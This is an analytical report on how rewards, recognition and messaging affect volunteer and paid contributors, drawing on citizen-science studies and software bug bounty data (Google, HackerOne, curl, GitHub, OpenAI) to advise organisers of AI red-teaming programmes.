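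Scientific American's *What Makes Wikipedia's Volunteer Editors Volunteer?* reports that the retention rate among new editors who received an award was 14 percent higher two months later than among those who did not. If 50 of every 100 newcomers without an award had stayed, for example, about 57 of every 100 recipients would have. A difference remained over the following year. The newcomers wrote under pseudonyms and could not use the award to further their careers, so they must have valued it for some other reason. Gallus suggests that it made them identify more closely with the Wikipedia community.

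An early thank-you therefore looks like a cheap way for a red-teaming organiser to reduce the number of people who test only once. It does not work on everyone, as the five barnstar recipients who stopped editing show. How the organiser chooses recipients also matters. *Managing the Public to Manage Data* (2017), a case study of Galaxy Zoo, found that some volunteers particularly liked being made to feel as valuable to the project as everyone else. A leaderboard would imply that most of them are less valuable than the top-ranked volunteers.

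Charness and Grieco found that ranking people improved their creative work, but their participants had come for a single paid session. Volunteers who dislike their rank can stop contributing. To avoid losing them, an organiser could thank every tester for their first reproducible report and reserve the leaderboard for those who ask to be on it.

### Telling people what the work is for

Many volunteers say they want to contribute, so explaining how their work helps may encourage them to do more, but the wording matters. In 2016, Jackson, Crowston and colleagues found that volunteers on the Zooniverse project Higgs Hunters took part more if a message told them when they were the first to see an image. Lee and colleagues compared different messages to volunteers and found that mentioning learning, contribution or contact with others worked better than a direct appeal to altruism. Red-teaming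 organisers could tell testers when they have chosen a topic nobody has tried. If testers respond as the Higgs Hunters volunteers did, the message would increase participation and improve coverage.

*Trade-offs in motivating volunteer effort* (Lyons and Zhang, 2019) also measured accuracy. Volunteers classified photographs of grazing land in northern Kenya by answering six questions about each, such as whether it showed trees or animals. Zooniverse emailed invitations to 3,300 randomly chosen members, 1,100 for each of three versions of the project. The versions differed only slightly, in their titles and in a sentence or so about why the work was valuable.

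| Added message | People who took part | Photographs classified correctly on all questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61 | 35% |
| The work will advance crowd science and machine learning | 72 | 49% |
| The work will save researchers' time and replace hired students | 64 | 45% |

Neither the message about science nor the one about saving researchers' time clearly changed how many people took part, but both reduced the number of photographs each person classified. People who read no message classified more than twice as many as those who read about saving time. Total time per person was about the same, so the people who classified fewer photographs took longer over each one. The gain in accuracy from the message about science is unlikely to be due to chance, but the gain from the message about saving time could be.

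The three groups produced similar numbers of accurate classifications per person, because higher accuracy made up for lower volume. However, Lyons and Zhang calculate that if the same pattern held with 260 people per version, those who read no message would have produced significantly more accurate classifications per person than those who read about saving time. An organiser who can easily discard wrong answers may therefore do better to leave out such a message. In red-teaming, somebody has to read every report, so fewer but more accurate reports are usually better.

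Lyons and Zhang could not tell whether the messages made people more careful or attracted more careful people, because volunteers read the message before deciding whether to take part. Fewer than half of the volunteers answered a questionnaire, but their answers suggest that the messages had some effect on who took part. Those who had read about saving researchers' time spent fewer hours on Zooniverse and were less likely to have worked in science. The message may have reassured people who doubted they could be useful. An organiser looking for testers without technical backgrounds could likewise explain what such people notice that engineers miss.

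In 2013, Chandler and Kapelner tested the effect of purpose on paid workers by hiring people on Mechanical Turk to label images of tumour cells. They told some of them that the labels would help medical researchers. These workers were more likely to take part than workers who received no explanation, and those who took part labelled more images.

Telling people that their work was useful increased how much each person did on Mechanical Turk but reduced it on Zooniverse. One possible explanation is that Zooniverse volunteers already assume they are helping science, so they read the message mainly as a request to take the work seriously. Someone paid a few cents to label images may not know the work is useful until an employer says so. The people paid to press keys in DellaVigna and Pope's experiment also tried harder when told that their work mattered. If paid red-teamers respond in the same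 way, organisers who pay them should still explain what happens to their reports.

### How paid and unpaid contributors choose tasks

In *Towards Fair and Equitable Incentives to Motivate Paid and Unpaid Crowd Contributions*, Wallace, Massachi and colleagues (2025) studied how paid and unpaid contributors weigh money against purpose on Drafty, a public spreadsheet of computer science professors that anyone can edit. Over about six weeks in 2023, the site had 2,723 unpaid visitors, and the researchers also hired 115 people at $8, $12 or $16 an hour to add missing professors.

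Wallace and colleagues checked the edits by hand and found that unpaid contributors were 1.9 times as accurate as paid ones on hard-to-find information and 1.5 times as accurate on information requiring expertise. This is weak evidence that payment makes people careless, because unpaid visitors could correct whatever they happened to know, while paid workers had to look up six facts about a professor they had probably never heard of. Unpaid contributors who completed a questionnaire also rated their knowledge of computer science at 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.4 to 2.9 for the paid groups.

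The questionnaire also asked 121 people to make 20 choices, each between two imaginary tasks. The tasks differed in pay, length, difficulty, who was asking and other features, so the researchers could measure how much each feature influenced the choices. Paid workers cared most about pay, while unpaid contributors cared most about whether the task seemed interesting, ethical or helpful to others.

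Unpaid contributors still preferred the highest rate on offer, although $16 an hour made a task only about half as attractive to them as to paid workers. They also liked 15-minute tasks slightly more than five-minute ones, whereas paid workers generally preferred shorter tasks. In both groups, people whose real edits had all been accurate gave less weight to pay and more to interest and helping others.

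The choices were hypothetical, few people took part, and each respondent had a one-in-four chance of winning a $25 gift card. The gift card may have mainly attracted visitors who cared more about money, in which case the results exaggerate how much unpaid contributors care about pay. The results still suggest that organisers should not advertise a paid exercise on pay alone, because the description of the task may do more to attract accurate testers.

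Accurate contributors also tended to prefer tasks that let them see and edit their work after submitting it. Red-teaming reports do not need to be final either, as the CSET researcher's revisions at DEF CON showed.

### From classifying galaxies to testing AI

People can usefully classify galaxies even if they only stay for ten minutes. Each picture is a separate task, a newcomer can start almost at once, and the project compares each answer with those of other volunteers. If every volunteer is right 80 percent of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of five will be right 94 percent of the time. The project can therefore use careless or inexperienced volunteers as long as it has plenty of them.

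When five red-teamers attack a chatbot in five different ways, the organiser cannot combine their results into a majority vote, and additional reports do not make a weak one stronger. But checking reported failures can be organised like Galaxy Zoo. Once someone submits a prompt that seems to cause a failure, the organiser can ask five volunteers to run it again and say whether the answer is harmful. Casual visitors could do this in a few minutes, while more committed testers look for new flaws.

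Finding those flaws usually takes longer than one visit. Across the seven Zooniverse projects, volunteers worked an average of 7 to 26 minutes on each day they took part. That is long enough to try a few jailbreaks from the internet, but not to learn how a system behaves and show that a failure is systematic. Sauermann and Franzoni also expect crowds to be less suitable for complex work that is hard to divide into small independent tasks. Retention therefore matters more in red-teaming than in image classification, where a new volunteer can easily replace one who leaves.

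A one-time visitor can still contribute something that a regular cannot. In red-teaming, the only Khmer speaker in an exercise may find a flaw with a single question, while a regular's hundredth jailbreak may add nothing new. This differs from Galaxy Zoo, where 100 classifications are roughly as useful from one person as from 50. If the most active tenth of testers make 79 percent of the attempts, an exercise with 500 people depends mostly on the habits and languages of 50. Organisers who want broad coverage should track which topics and languages people have tried, as well as the number of attempts, and invite people who can cover the missing ones.

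The early surge of interest is also a problem because volunteers who join in a model's first week may be gone by the time a later version needs testing. Developers update AI systems, and an update can introduce new flaws, whereas a photograph of a galaxy stays the same until a volunteer looks at it. Sauermann and Franzoni recommend crowds for work that can be done at any time, such as searching an archive, rather than for continuous monitoring. An organiser could hold a new event for each major version and pay a small team to test in between.

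Keeping volunteers for as long as possible may not be desirable. Nearly 9 percent of the people surveyed gave the beauty of the galaxy pictures as their main reason for taking part, but red-teamers may spend their time reading abuse, descriptions of violence or encouragement to commit suicide. An award or a message about public safety could persuade some of them to continue when they would otherwise have stopped for their own good. For distressing topics, an organiser may do better to limit each person's hours and recruit more people, even if that means losing some of the skill that comes with practice.

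## What higher rewards did to software bug bounties

Software companies have paid strangers to find flaws for much longer than AI developers have, and they keep a record of every report. Google opened its Vulnerability Reward Program in 2010. By July 2024, when TechRadar published *Google reveals major increase in bug bounty rewards*, it had spent more than $50 million on over 15,000 vulnerabilities. The increase in rewards gave researchers a rare chance to see how experienced bug hunters respond to higher pay for the same work.

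### What Google changed

Google raised its highest posted reward from $31,337 to $101,010. This reward applies to flaws that let attackers run their own programs on Google's servers through its most sensitive products. The same kind of flaw in a low-priority product still earned $1,337 to $5,000, so the new rates gave hunters a reason to change targets as well as to work harder. Google's engineers said the company raised rewards because bugs took much longer to find as its systems became more secure.

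Google also began adjusting rewards for report quality. According to TechRadar, a poor report earned 50% of the listed amount and an exceptional one earned 150%.

### Did the money make the difference?

Researchers later analysed 957 bugs that 487 people reported in 2023 and 2024, covering the 18 months before the increase and the six months after it. They left out duplicates and bugs found at Google's hacking events or under its research grants. The average number of bugs per month rose by about 37 percent, from roughly 36 to 50.

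Chance variation from month to month would rarely produce a rise that large. But a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of the reward from that of other events in the same months, such as the release of a new product full of bugs. The analysts therefore looked at two other Google programmes, one for abuse of its products and one for open-source software, whose posted rewards had stayed the same. Reports to those programmes rose by only 11 percent, from 14.9 to 16.5 a month, which suggests that most of the 37 percent rise was specific to the programme with the higher rewards.

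The two programmes are an imperfect comparison because they receive few reports and their average payment per bug rose by 76 percent even though the price list had not changed. Google (2025) also reports that total payouts in the abuse programme grew by 40 percent in 2024.

The analysts also used a regression discontinuity. They fitted one trend line to the months before July 2024 and another to the months after, then checked whether the second line started higher than the first one ended. If reports had been climbing steadily all along, the lines would meet. An early version of the analysis estimated a jump of 13 bugs a month, but the data were consistent with anything from a fall of 2.5 to a rise of 28.6. The second line was also steeper, as one would expect if serious bugs take months to find, but chance could explain that too, and six months is very little data for fitting a line.

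In October 2024, Google also moved its cloud products into a separate programme with similarly high rewards. Cloud bugs had made up about 40 percent of reports, and the launch itself may have attracted hunters. When the analysts removed cloud bugs from both periods, the increase in the total number of bugs disappeared. This comparison may understate the effect of the rewards, because in December Google gave a large grant to some of its best hunters, which took them away from ordinary bug hunting. Either way, the evidence that higher rewards increased the total is weak.

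The evidence is stronger for the most valuable reports. Reviewers mark some reports as high merit, usually because they are unusually well written and often because they are also original. The number of these reports rose from 27 in the 18 months before the reward increase (1.50 a month) to 28 in the six months after (4.67 a month). Over the same periods, the number of bugs reported in the most sensitive targets rose from six to 20. Both increases remained when the analysts excluded cloud bugs.

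### Calculating the response

Elasticity is the percentage change in findings divided by the percentage change in reward. It makes it possible to compare a programme that doubled its payments with one that raised them by a tenth. For high-merit reports, the calculation has three steps:

1. The number of reports rose by 4.67 − 1.50 = 3.17 a month, and 3.17 / 1.50 is an increase of 211 percent.
2. The average payment for such a report rose by about 158 percent.
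3. The elasticity is 211 / 158, or about 1.34.

A 10 percent rise in payment therefore went with about 13 percent more high-merit reports. The early version of the analysis included slightly more of these reports from after the increase, and its estimate was 2.16, with a plausible range of 0.70 to 9.00. With so few reports, reclassifying a handful can change the result substantially.

For all bugs together, the elasticity was only about 0.2. The difference matters for an organiser's budget. Suppose a programme receives 100 reports at $1,000 each and doubles the payment:

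| | Elasticity 0.2 | Elasticity 1.34 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports after doubling | 120 | 234 |
| Total paid, up from $100,000 | $240,000 | $468,000 |
| Cost of each additional report | $7,000 | About $2,750 |

At the lower elasticity, most of the new money goes to people who would have reported their bugs anyway. *Critical Care Medicine* had the same problem when it paid its referees. Google largely avoided it with the most sensitive targets, because hardly anyone had been reporting bugs in them. Based on average payments before and after the increase, each additional report cost about $17,600, only slightly more than the $16,600 paid for a typical report.

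The elasticity for those targets was high, at 7.24, but very uncertain, with a plausible range from 2.2 to 32.4. Reports rose by 900 percent while the average payment rose by 124 percent. If hunters had found 12 such bugs in the first 18 months instead of six, the same calculation would have given about 3.2. Google also redrew its categories of target when it raised the rewards, so some of the increase could come from how it sorted the bugs.

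The elasticity was only 0.24 for bugs that reviewers rated high or critical in severity. Severity refers to how much damage an attack could do, and the category of target to what the attacker gets into. Severe bugs made up a slightly larger share of reports after the increase, but chance could explain the difference. Hunters seem to have moved towards Google's most important products and written better reports, though it isn't clear that they found attacks that were more dangerous.

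All these elasticities use the average amount Google paid, which depends on what hunters submit. Better bugs earn more even if posted rewards stay the same, as probably happened in the comparison programmes. Measured against the top posted reward, which rose by 222 percent, the elasticity for high-merit reports would be 0.95 instead of 1.34.

The quality bonus makes the high-merit result even harder to interpret. Google raised the basic bounty and introduced the bonus at the same time, and either change could have persuaded hunters to take more care. Reviewers may also have labelled more reports excellent once the label affected payment. If the bonus was the main cause, a red-teaming organiser could pay extra for reproducible, well-documented reports without raising the basic bounty. Google's data cannot show whether it was, but a programme could test this by introducing the two changes at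 different times.

### Who responded

More high-merit reports could come from existing hunters or from new ones. The analysts counted anyone who had sent Google a report between 2018 and the July 2024 reward increase as a veteran. Veterans found fewer bugs in total after the increase, which is normal, since some leave in any half-year and others run out of ideas. But they found more bugs in the most sensitive targets and wrote more high-merit reports. The simplest explanation is that the new rewards redirected their effort.

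Veteran bug hunters moved toward products with higher rewards, as Gal-Or and colleagues would predict, but this did not seem to reduce reports on Google's lowest-priority products, where rewards had not changed. Those reports rose slightly, though the increase could have been due to chance.

After rewards rose, about as many people sent in a first report each month as before, and the great majority of newcomers never found a genuine bug. But a small group of newcomers now found many bugs in their first six months, including valuable ones, and no single person accounted for the change.

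These newcomers may have been more skilled than earlier ones, and some may have left other companies' programmes. Both would be selection effects. Newcomers may also have worked harder because the pay was better. If hunters whoHad left other programmes stopped finding equally serious bugs there, their move would not have improved security overall. The analysts had records only of what each person reported to Google, so they could not separate these explanations.

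They suggest that Google has two kinds of contributor. Incidental researchers come across bugs while using a product or doing their job, or hunt for them as a hobby. The payment has to justify the effort of reproducing and writing up a bug, but raising it further makes little difference to how many they find. Professional researchers rely on bug hunting as a major source of income and choose companies and targets accordingly. Incidental researchers are the majority, which would explain why the number of newcomers barely changed while the number of valuable reports rose.

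The distinction fits the results, but nobody asked the hunters which kind they were. Incidental researchers can also be just as useful in AI testing. A pharmacist might notice that a chatbot gives the wrong dose for a child, an error that a professional jailbreaker might never look for. Raising the bounty from $500 to $5,000 will not make the pharmacist notice more errors. A short reporting form might do more than a higher bounty to get them to report the errors they already notice.

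In their first year, Google's AI bounties brought in more than 150 reports and paid a little over $55,000, or roughly $370 a report. One report in six led to a key improvement. A live hacking event on Google's language-model products produced 35 reports and paid more than $87,000, or about $2,500 a report. Google chose the targets and participants for the event, so the difference in payment per report does not measure the effect of higher pay, but it suggests how much more an organiser may have to budget for each report from experts.

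### After the first six months

The number of bugs reported to the main programme kept growing until at least September 2025, but the most valuable kinds, high-merit reports and bugs in the most sensitive targets, tapered off later in 2025. Hunters may have already found the more accessible of these in late 2024. If so, part of the original increase was a one-time gain from bugs that had not been worth anyone's time at the old rewards.

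More newcomers also arrived in 2025, and more of them found real bugs. News of the higher rewards may have taken time to spread, or AI tools may have made bug hunting easier for beginners. Google had added AI products to the abuse programme, which increased reports there and made it unsuitable as a comparison. Other companies raised their own rewards in the same year.

Little can be inferred from the later growth in Google's total spending. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* reports payments of more than $17 million, up over 40 percent from 2024, but nearly $3 million of that was paid at four invitation-only hacking events. In 2026, Google cut its standard Chrome rewards and raised its top Android rewards in response to a surge in AI-assisted reports, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties*.

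Reports can also become fewer and more serious for reasons unrelated to pay. In 2024, Google received 8 percent fewer submissions about Android and its devices but 2 percent more critical and high-severity vulnerabilities. Bug hunters said the main difficulty was Android's improved security, and when the easy bugs are gone, the average remaining bug is more serious.

### Smaller companies and smaller bounties

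Most organisers of red-teaming events cannot offer $100,000. *Hacking for good* (Sridhar and Ng, 2021) studied programmes with much lower rewards on HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies. Its data covered more than 50,000 valid reports from August 2014 to January 2020. The median bounty was $367, and the median programme received four valid reports a month.

They estimated that the elasticity of reports with respect to bounty size was between 0.1 and 0.2 for a typical programme. In their main results, doubling the average bounty was associated with about half a report more per month. A programme that received four reports a month at $367 each would receive about four and a half at $734, and its monthly bill would rise from about $1,470 to $3,300.

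Sridhar and Ng conclude that hackers are largely motivated by things other than money, such as experience, reputation or altruism, but the low elasticity does not prove this. Someone who cares only about money will still report few additional bugs if the remaining ones are very hard to find. Those who depend on being paid may also work little more at a higher rate if their hours are already full. What hackers say about their motives is better evidence.

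The estimate is probably too low, as Sridhar and Ng acknowledge, because they could not account for each bug's severity. Severe bugs earn more and are harder to find, so in a month with a high average bounty, hunters may have spent their time on a few difficult bugs. Counting reports would then make higher bounties look ineffective. Companies may also raise their bounties because they are receiving fewer reports, which would hide some of the benefit. Sridhar and Ng corrected statistically for similar problems with two other factors, the arrival of new programmes and the time companies took to fix bugs, but not for the bounties.

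Even so, Sridhar and Ng's result is very close to the 0.2 for all of Google's bugs, despite the large difference in rewards. HackerOne's managers also described to them a split similar to the one between Google's two kinds of contributor. Beginners want exposure and care least about the reward, while the best hackers have other options and respond more to it. A count that weights all valid reports equally will mostly reflect the less responsive majority.

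A company's fame and size had little effect on how many valid reports it received. A company at the 75th percentile of revenue received only 0.05 more valid reports a month than one at the 25th percentile. That is encouraging for a small organisation that wants outsiders to test its AI system. However, every company in the data paid HackerOne to manage its programme, and the platform's existing pool of hackers may have made up for a small company's obscurity.

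### Why programmes need new people

A programme can find more bugs by raising its rewards or by changing who takes part. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) examined 35 public programmes on HackerOne. Discoveries peaked within weeks of launch and then declined roughly in proportion to 1/t^0.4, where t is the time since launch. On that curve, a programme receives about 40 percent as many valid reports in its tenth week as in its first, and about 21 percent as many after a year.

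The decline occurs partly because bugs become scarcer for everyone and partly because each hunter runs out of ideas. Maillart and colleagues found that a hunter's chance of finding another bug in the same programme fell faster than the rewards rose. They estimated that the expected payoff from a hunter's tenth bug in a programme was about 35 percent of the payoff from the first. Across all programmes together, the expected payoff grew slowly with each bug, so hunters did better by switching programmes.

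The number of bugs found in a programme was proportional to its number of hunters raised to the power of 1.10, so programmes with twice as many hunters found about 2.14 times as many bugs. This seems to contradict the theoretical models in which hunters in a larger crowd duplicate each other's work or discourage each other. But programmes with plenty of bugs also attract more hunters, so the pattern does not show that adding 100 hunters to a programme that already has 100 would more than double the number of bugs found.

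Maillart and colleagues attribute the value of newcomers to their different skills and ways of thinking. Each person tries things that others would not, but cannot easily change their own approach once it stops working. Maillart and colleagues recommend spending more on recruiting people who have never tested a system than on keeping those who have already done well. They also suggest drawing attention to major updates, which bring new bugs to find, and temporarily raising rewards at those times.

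Google's veterans are a partial exception, since they found more valuable bugs after Google raised its rewards. They evidently still had the ability, but had run out of targets worth their time at the old rates. A red-teaming organiser whose regulars have stopped finding anything new could try a higher bounty on a neglected kind of flaw before replacing them. If they still find nothing new, the organiser needs people who speak other languages or work in other professions.

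Programmes may compete for new people. In the data that Maillart and colleagues used, existing programmes each received slightly over one report fewer for every new programme launched in a month. Sridhar and Ng, whose data included private programmes, found no significant effect of new programmes, but they did confirm the effect of age. A programme older than three-quarters of the others received 2.56 fewer valid reports a month than one older than only a quarter of them, a large difference when the median is four.

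Bounty records are a poor guide to how thoroughly people have tested a system because they leave out unsuccessful searches. A decline in reports could mean that the system has become safer, that bounty hunters have lost interest, or that they are all still trying the same methods. An AI developer whose reports fell would need testers' logs to tell which of these had happened.

### Higher pay is not the same as pay

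These results don't show what happens when an organiser starts paying volunteers. Google already offered up to $31,337 before the increase. Sridhar and Ng included only programmes that paid cash, and Maillart and colleagues studied programmes that disclosed the rewards they paid. Everyone in the data had chosen to report bugs to a company that offered money, so the data exclude people who would take part only in an unpaid civic project.

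Elasticity cannot measure the effect of introducing payment where there was none, because calculating it requires dividing by the original reward, and an increase from $0 to $100 has no defined percentage. The experiments in which payment did harm mostly compared no payment with a small one. Bug hunters could respond well to every increase above $100 and still have given more of their time when no money was offered.

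Paid and unpaid programmes also differ in ways other than payment. In a HackerOne survey of 1,698 leading hackers, cited by Sridhar and Ng, nearly a quarter had kept a vulnerability to themselves for fear of legal trouble, because the company had no policy on how to report it. If a company introduces a bounty and a promise not to sue at the same time, the promise will account for some of the new reports. To measure the effect of the money, the company would have to make the promise for all its products first and then add bounties to some of them at random.

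## Bug bounties when reports became cheap to write

Writing a convincing bug report used to take hours, even if the bug did not exist. AI tools can now write one in minutes. In 2026, the software project curl stopped paying for reports, GitHub cut its public rewards and Google closed part of a bounty programme, all partly because of a flood of reports written with AI. OpenAI instead raised its rewards.

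### Why people send worthless reports

Someone who cares only about money will send a report if p × R is greater than c, where p is the chance that the organiser accepts it, R is the reward and c is the cost of writing it. Suppose a bounty pays $500 and a careless sender's unchecked reports each have a 1 percent chance of acceptance, so each is worth $5 on average. Writing one by hand isn't worthwhile if it takes two hours that the sender values at $40. But if an AI tool writes it for $1, the sender gains $4 on average and has a reason to send hundreds.

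The organiser bears most of the cost. If staff paid $50 an hour need three hours to assess each report, 100 of these reports cost $15,000 to assess. They contain about one real flaw, for which the organiser pays another $500, leaving the senders with a combined profit of $400.

The example also includes a careful tester who spends $200 worth of time on each report and is right on 60 percent of them. The table shows each sender's expected gain or loss per report.

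| Offer | Careless sender | Careful tester |
|---|---|---|
| $500 reward | +$4.00 | +$100 |
| $250 reward | +$1.50 | −$50 |
| No reward | −$1.00 | −$200 |
| $500 reward, with a $10 deposit that the sender loses if the report is rejected | −$5.90 | +$96 |

Halving the reward drives away the careful tester, who stops when it falls below $333, but not the careless sender, who continues until it falls below $100. Removing the reward stops both, unless the careful tester has another reason to report flaws.

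A deposit works better because the careless sender nearly always loses it. Here, anything above about $4 is enough, but the deposit has to rise with the reward. If the reward were $5,000 and the careless sender still had a 1 percent chance of getting it, the deposit would have to be about $50, which could put off an honest beginner.

A reputation threshold limits how many reports a stranger can send. Suppose a programme accepts four reports from each newcomer and then excludes anyone with no confirmed reports. About 96 percent of careless senders would fail, compared with fewer than 3 percent of careful testers. Each careless sender could waste at most 12 hours of staff time, if opening a second account is difficult.

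### curl stops paying

curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, with billions of installations. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, opened a bounty on HackerOne in April 2019. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), he credits it with 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, for which hunters received more than $100,000.

In an earlier post, *curl bug-bounty stats*, Stenberg gave the average award as $1,220 and the share of reports that were real vulnerabilities as 15.4 percent. That share fell below 5 percent in 2025. Stenberg wrote in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025) that the seven-person security team took hours to several days to assess a report. Even if each report took only three hours at $50 an hour, the triage needed to find one real vulnerability would have cost about $980 at the old rate and $3,000 at the new one. A sponsor, the Internet Bug Bounty,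 paid the awards, but curl's maintainers did the triage.

Stenberg ended the rewards on 31 January 2026 to remove the incentive to invent bugs. At the same time, he moved reporting from HackerOne to GitHub. In his weekly letter of 12 February, he wrote that fewer reports were arriving but that this might be a temporary effect of leaving HackerOne. Some of them still described invented bugs. Later that month, in *curl security moves again* (2026), he called the move to GitHub a mistake, and curl returned to HackerOne without bringing back the rewards.

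The lull was short. Stenberg wrote in his letter of 11 April 2026 that reports that year were arriving at a little over twice the 2025 rate. daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*, which summarizes another of his April posts, adds that the confirmed share had recovered to about 15 or 16 percent. By May the team was receiving more than one report a day, according to a post by Stenberg that Willison (2026) quotes.

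| Period | Cash rewards | Reports | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier years of the bounty | Yes | About 6 a month | 15.4% |
| September 2025 | Yes | 3 to 4 a week | Below 5% in 2025 |
| Early February 2026 | No | Fewer than before | Not given |
| April 2026 | No | A little over double the 2025 rate | About 15–16% |
| May 2026 | No | More than one a day | Not given |
| October 2026, busiest days | No | About 10 a day | Not given |

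curl therefore kept receiving reports of real vulnerabilities without paying for them, and more often than before. At the rates in the table, it received fewer than one a month in September 2025. If the April share still held in May, it was receiving at least four a month. Stenberg's *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026) announced fixes for 22 in one October release, a quarter as many as the bounty had produced in nearly seven years. Some of the 22 may have come from the project's own checks.

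Vulnerability reports still took up much of the curl maintainers' time. The maintainers accepted none in July, according to the Russian-language news item *curl возобновляет приём отчётов об уязвимостях после месячного перерыва* (2026), but Stenberg's letter of 24 October 2026 describes spending most of a week sorting, fixing and dismissing new ones. Two days later, curl began handling all but the most serious reports in public, so that anyone could help assess them. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg called this a survival strategy. AI red-teaming organisers could not safely handle a report in public if it contained a prompt that extracts weapons instructions.

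Higher-quality reports take longer to process, and people running the same tools send duplicates, according to Stenberg's slides for an October talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026). A red-teaming event could also get duplicates if its testers all used one AI tool to generate attacks, so the number of reports would rise but coverage would hardly improve.

### Was it the money?

By October, invented bugs had almost disappeared from curl's reports. The timing does not prove that ending the rewards caused this. In *ignore the slop* (2026), Stenberg dates the change to the spring, months after the last reward, and says all of the hundreds of recent reports involved AI. When someone on social media asked what curl had done to improve quality, a reply apparently from Stenberg's account, bagder, said "we changed nothing, the tooling changed".

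Better tools alone could produce this result. In 2025, someone who asked an AI tool for a vulnerability in curl often got a fictional one. A year later, the same request was more likely to turn up a real bug. People who would once have reported invented bugs may now be reporting real ones.

Money alone probably did not cause the original flood of reports either. HackerOne compared curl with other open-source programmes that paid bounties, including Ruby, Node and Rails, and found no meaningful increase in reports to those programmes over the same year. Stenberg suspected that money was a large part of the explanation, but could not say why curl suffered more than the others.

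Google's open-source programme, one of the two that researchers had used as a comparison for the 2024 reward increase, still offered cash in 2026. *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Google said the "vast majority" of the automated submissions it received were not valid. This may not be much worse than curl's experience without rewards. About 85 percent of curl's reports in April were not vulnerabilities either, but many described ordinary bugs, which curl's maintainers could use and a bounty programme might count as invalid.

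Curl's records indicate that good reports kept arriving after the project ended cash rewards, and that the change may have reduced invented ones. Nobody can tell how many more good reports would have arrived if the rewards had stayed in place.

Node.js, another sponsored project, may eventually provide better evidence than curl. The Internet Bug Bounty later paused its payments, but Node.js continued to accept unpaid reports through HackerOne, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. Because Node.js kept the same platform, a count of its reports before and after the pause would be easier to interpret than curl's, although AI tools would still have improved in the meantime.

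### GitHub separates newcomers from regulars

GitHub, which hosts software projects, kept paying for bug reports but divided its bug hunters into two groups. GitHub's *Next chapter* (2026) announced lower rewards for the public and a permanent invitation-only programme for people with a good record, starting on 27 July.

| Severity | Public reward | Invitation-only reward | Findings needed to qualify |
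|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 | 7 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 | 4 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 | 2 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more | 1 |

Before GitHub cut its public rewards, they were at least twice as high at every level, and a critical finding earned $20,000 to $30,000 or more, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026). GitHub also began requiring a minimum HackerOne reputation score, though people below it can send up to four reports while they establish a record.

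On its own, a lower public reward could drive careful testers away before careless senders, as in the first table. The invitation-only programme reduces that risk by offering higher rates that a careless sender is unlikely to qualify for. A hunter who reports two high-severity flaws earns $10,000 and qualifies for those rates, so the next two are worth $40,000.

Someone who comes across one flaw while using GitHub gets the lower reward and may never qualify for more. If pay influences such people as little as it seemed to at Google, GitHub may not lose many of their reports.

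GitHub gave no report counts from before or after the change. It also introduced the lower rewards, the private programme and the reputation threshold together, so it is impossible to tell from total reports which of them worked. Comparing the weeks before and after 27 July would be misleading too, because anything submitted before that date earned the old rewards, and hunters who had heard the news had good reason to submit early.

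GitHub received more legitimate reports as well as more careless ones, according to its earlier post *Raising the bar*. Even a filter that removed every worthless report would therefore leave GitHub with more work than before.

### Google demands proof, then closes the door

According to CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026), Google's open-source bug bounty programme began requiring stronger proof for some submissions in March 2026, after receiving reports of imaginary attacks and trivial bugs. On 1 October, Google stopped accepting any reports of vulnerabilities in its open-source products. It promised an update in the first quarter of 2027.

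The stricter rule may have failed partly because AI also made proof easier to produce. Stenberg notes that writing code to demonstrate a bug was once a difficult part of the job and now takes "just a prompt or two". Requiring evidence deters careless senders only if the evidence is hard to produce or the organiser can check it automatically.

The freeze was narrower than some headlines implied. *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* (Poireault, 2026) notes that Google still accepted reports about the supply chain, the systems it uses to build and distribute its software. Its other bounty programmes stayed open. The open-source programme had paid between $100 and $31,337 per flaw, so the freeze also closed a route for valuable reports. That loss is impossible to estimate because Google did not publish how many valid reports it had been receiving.

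Google directed bug hunters to another programme that pays for security improvements to its open-source code. Paying for repairs can reduce the work of checking, because software can test a proposed change before a person looks at it. In January, Stenberg said careless code contributions were not a problem for curl because it ran about 200 automatic checks on each one. By October, AI-assisted contributions, some of poor quality, had increased so steeply that curl limited each contributor to two open contributions at a time.

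### OpenAI raises its rewards

In November 2026, a month after Google's freeze, OpenAI raised its rewards for reporting security flaws in its software. Separate bounties cover harmful model behaviour. Pogorelec reports that the midpoints of the reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. A critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT can now earn a basic reward of up to $30,000.

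OpenAI's *Security on the path to AGI* had raised the limit for exceptional findings from $20,000 to $100,000, and it stayed there. Bonuses bring the new maximum to $172,000. One bonus multiplies the basic reward for good reports, and a five-level loyalty scheme pays more to people at higher levels.

In the earlier example, quadrupling the $500 reward would raise a careless sender's expected profit from $4 to $19 a report, so OpenAI should expect more worthless reports unless something else keeps them out. The bonuses avoid this problem because they go only to well-documented reports. A 50 percent bonus on a $2,000 reward would earn the careful tester another $600 on average and add nothing for a sender who never documented anything.

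OpenAI also promised to top up rewards it had paid in the previous 30 days. This may stop hunters from holding back a flaw when they expect rewards to rise, though it cannot have improved reports already written.

One month is too short to judge the results. Any future count will also have to allow for other testing, since OpenAI announced that security researchers from the firm Cathedral would use its models to look for weaknesses in its systems. If they find the easier flaws first, higher rewards could appear to produce fewer reports.

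### Letting AI sort the reports

Organisers and bounty platforms can also use AI to make triage cheaper. In the first example, a filter that rejected 90 of the 99 worthless reports would cut the cost of reading from $15,000 to $1,500. But if it also rejected the one report of a real flaw, the organiser might never learn of that flaw.

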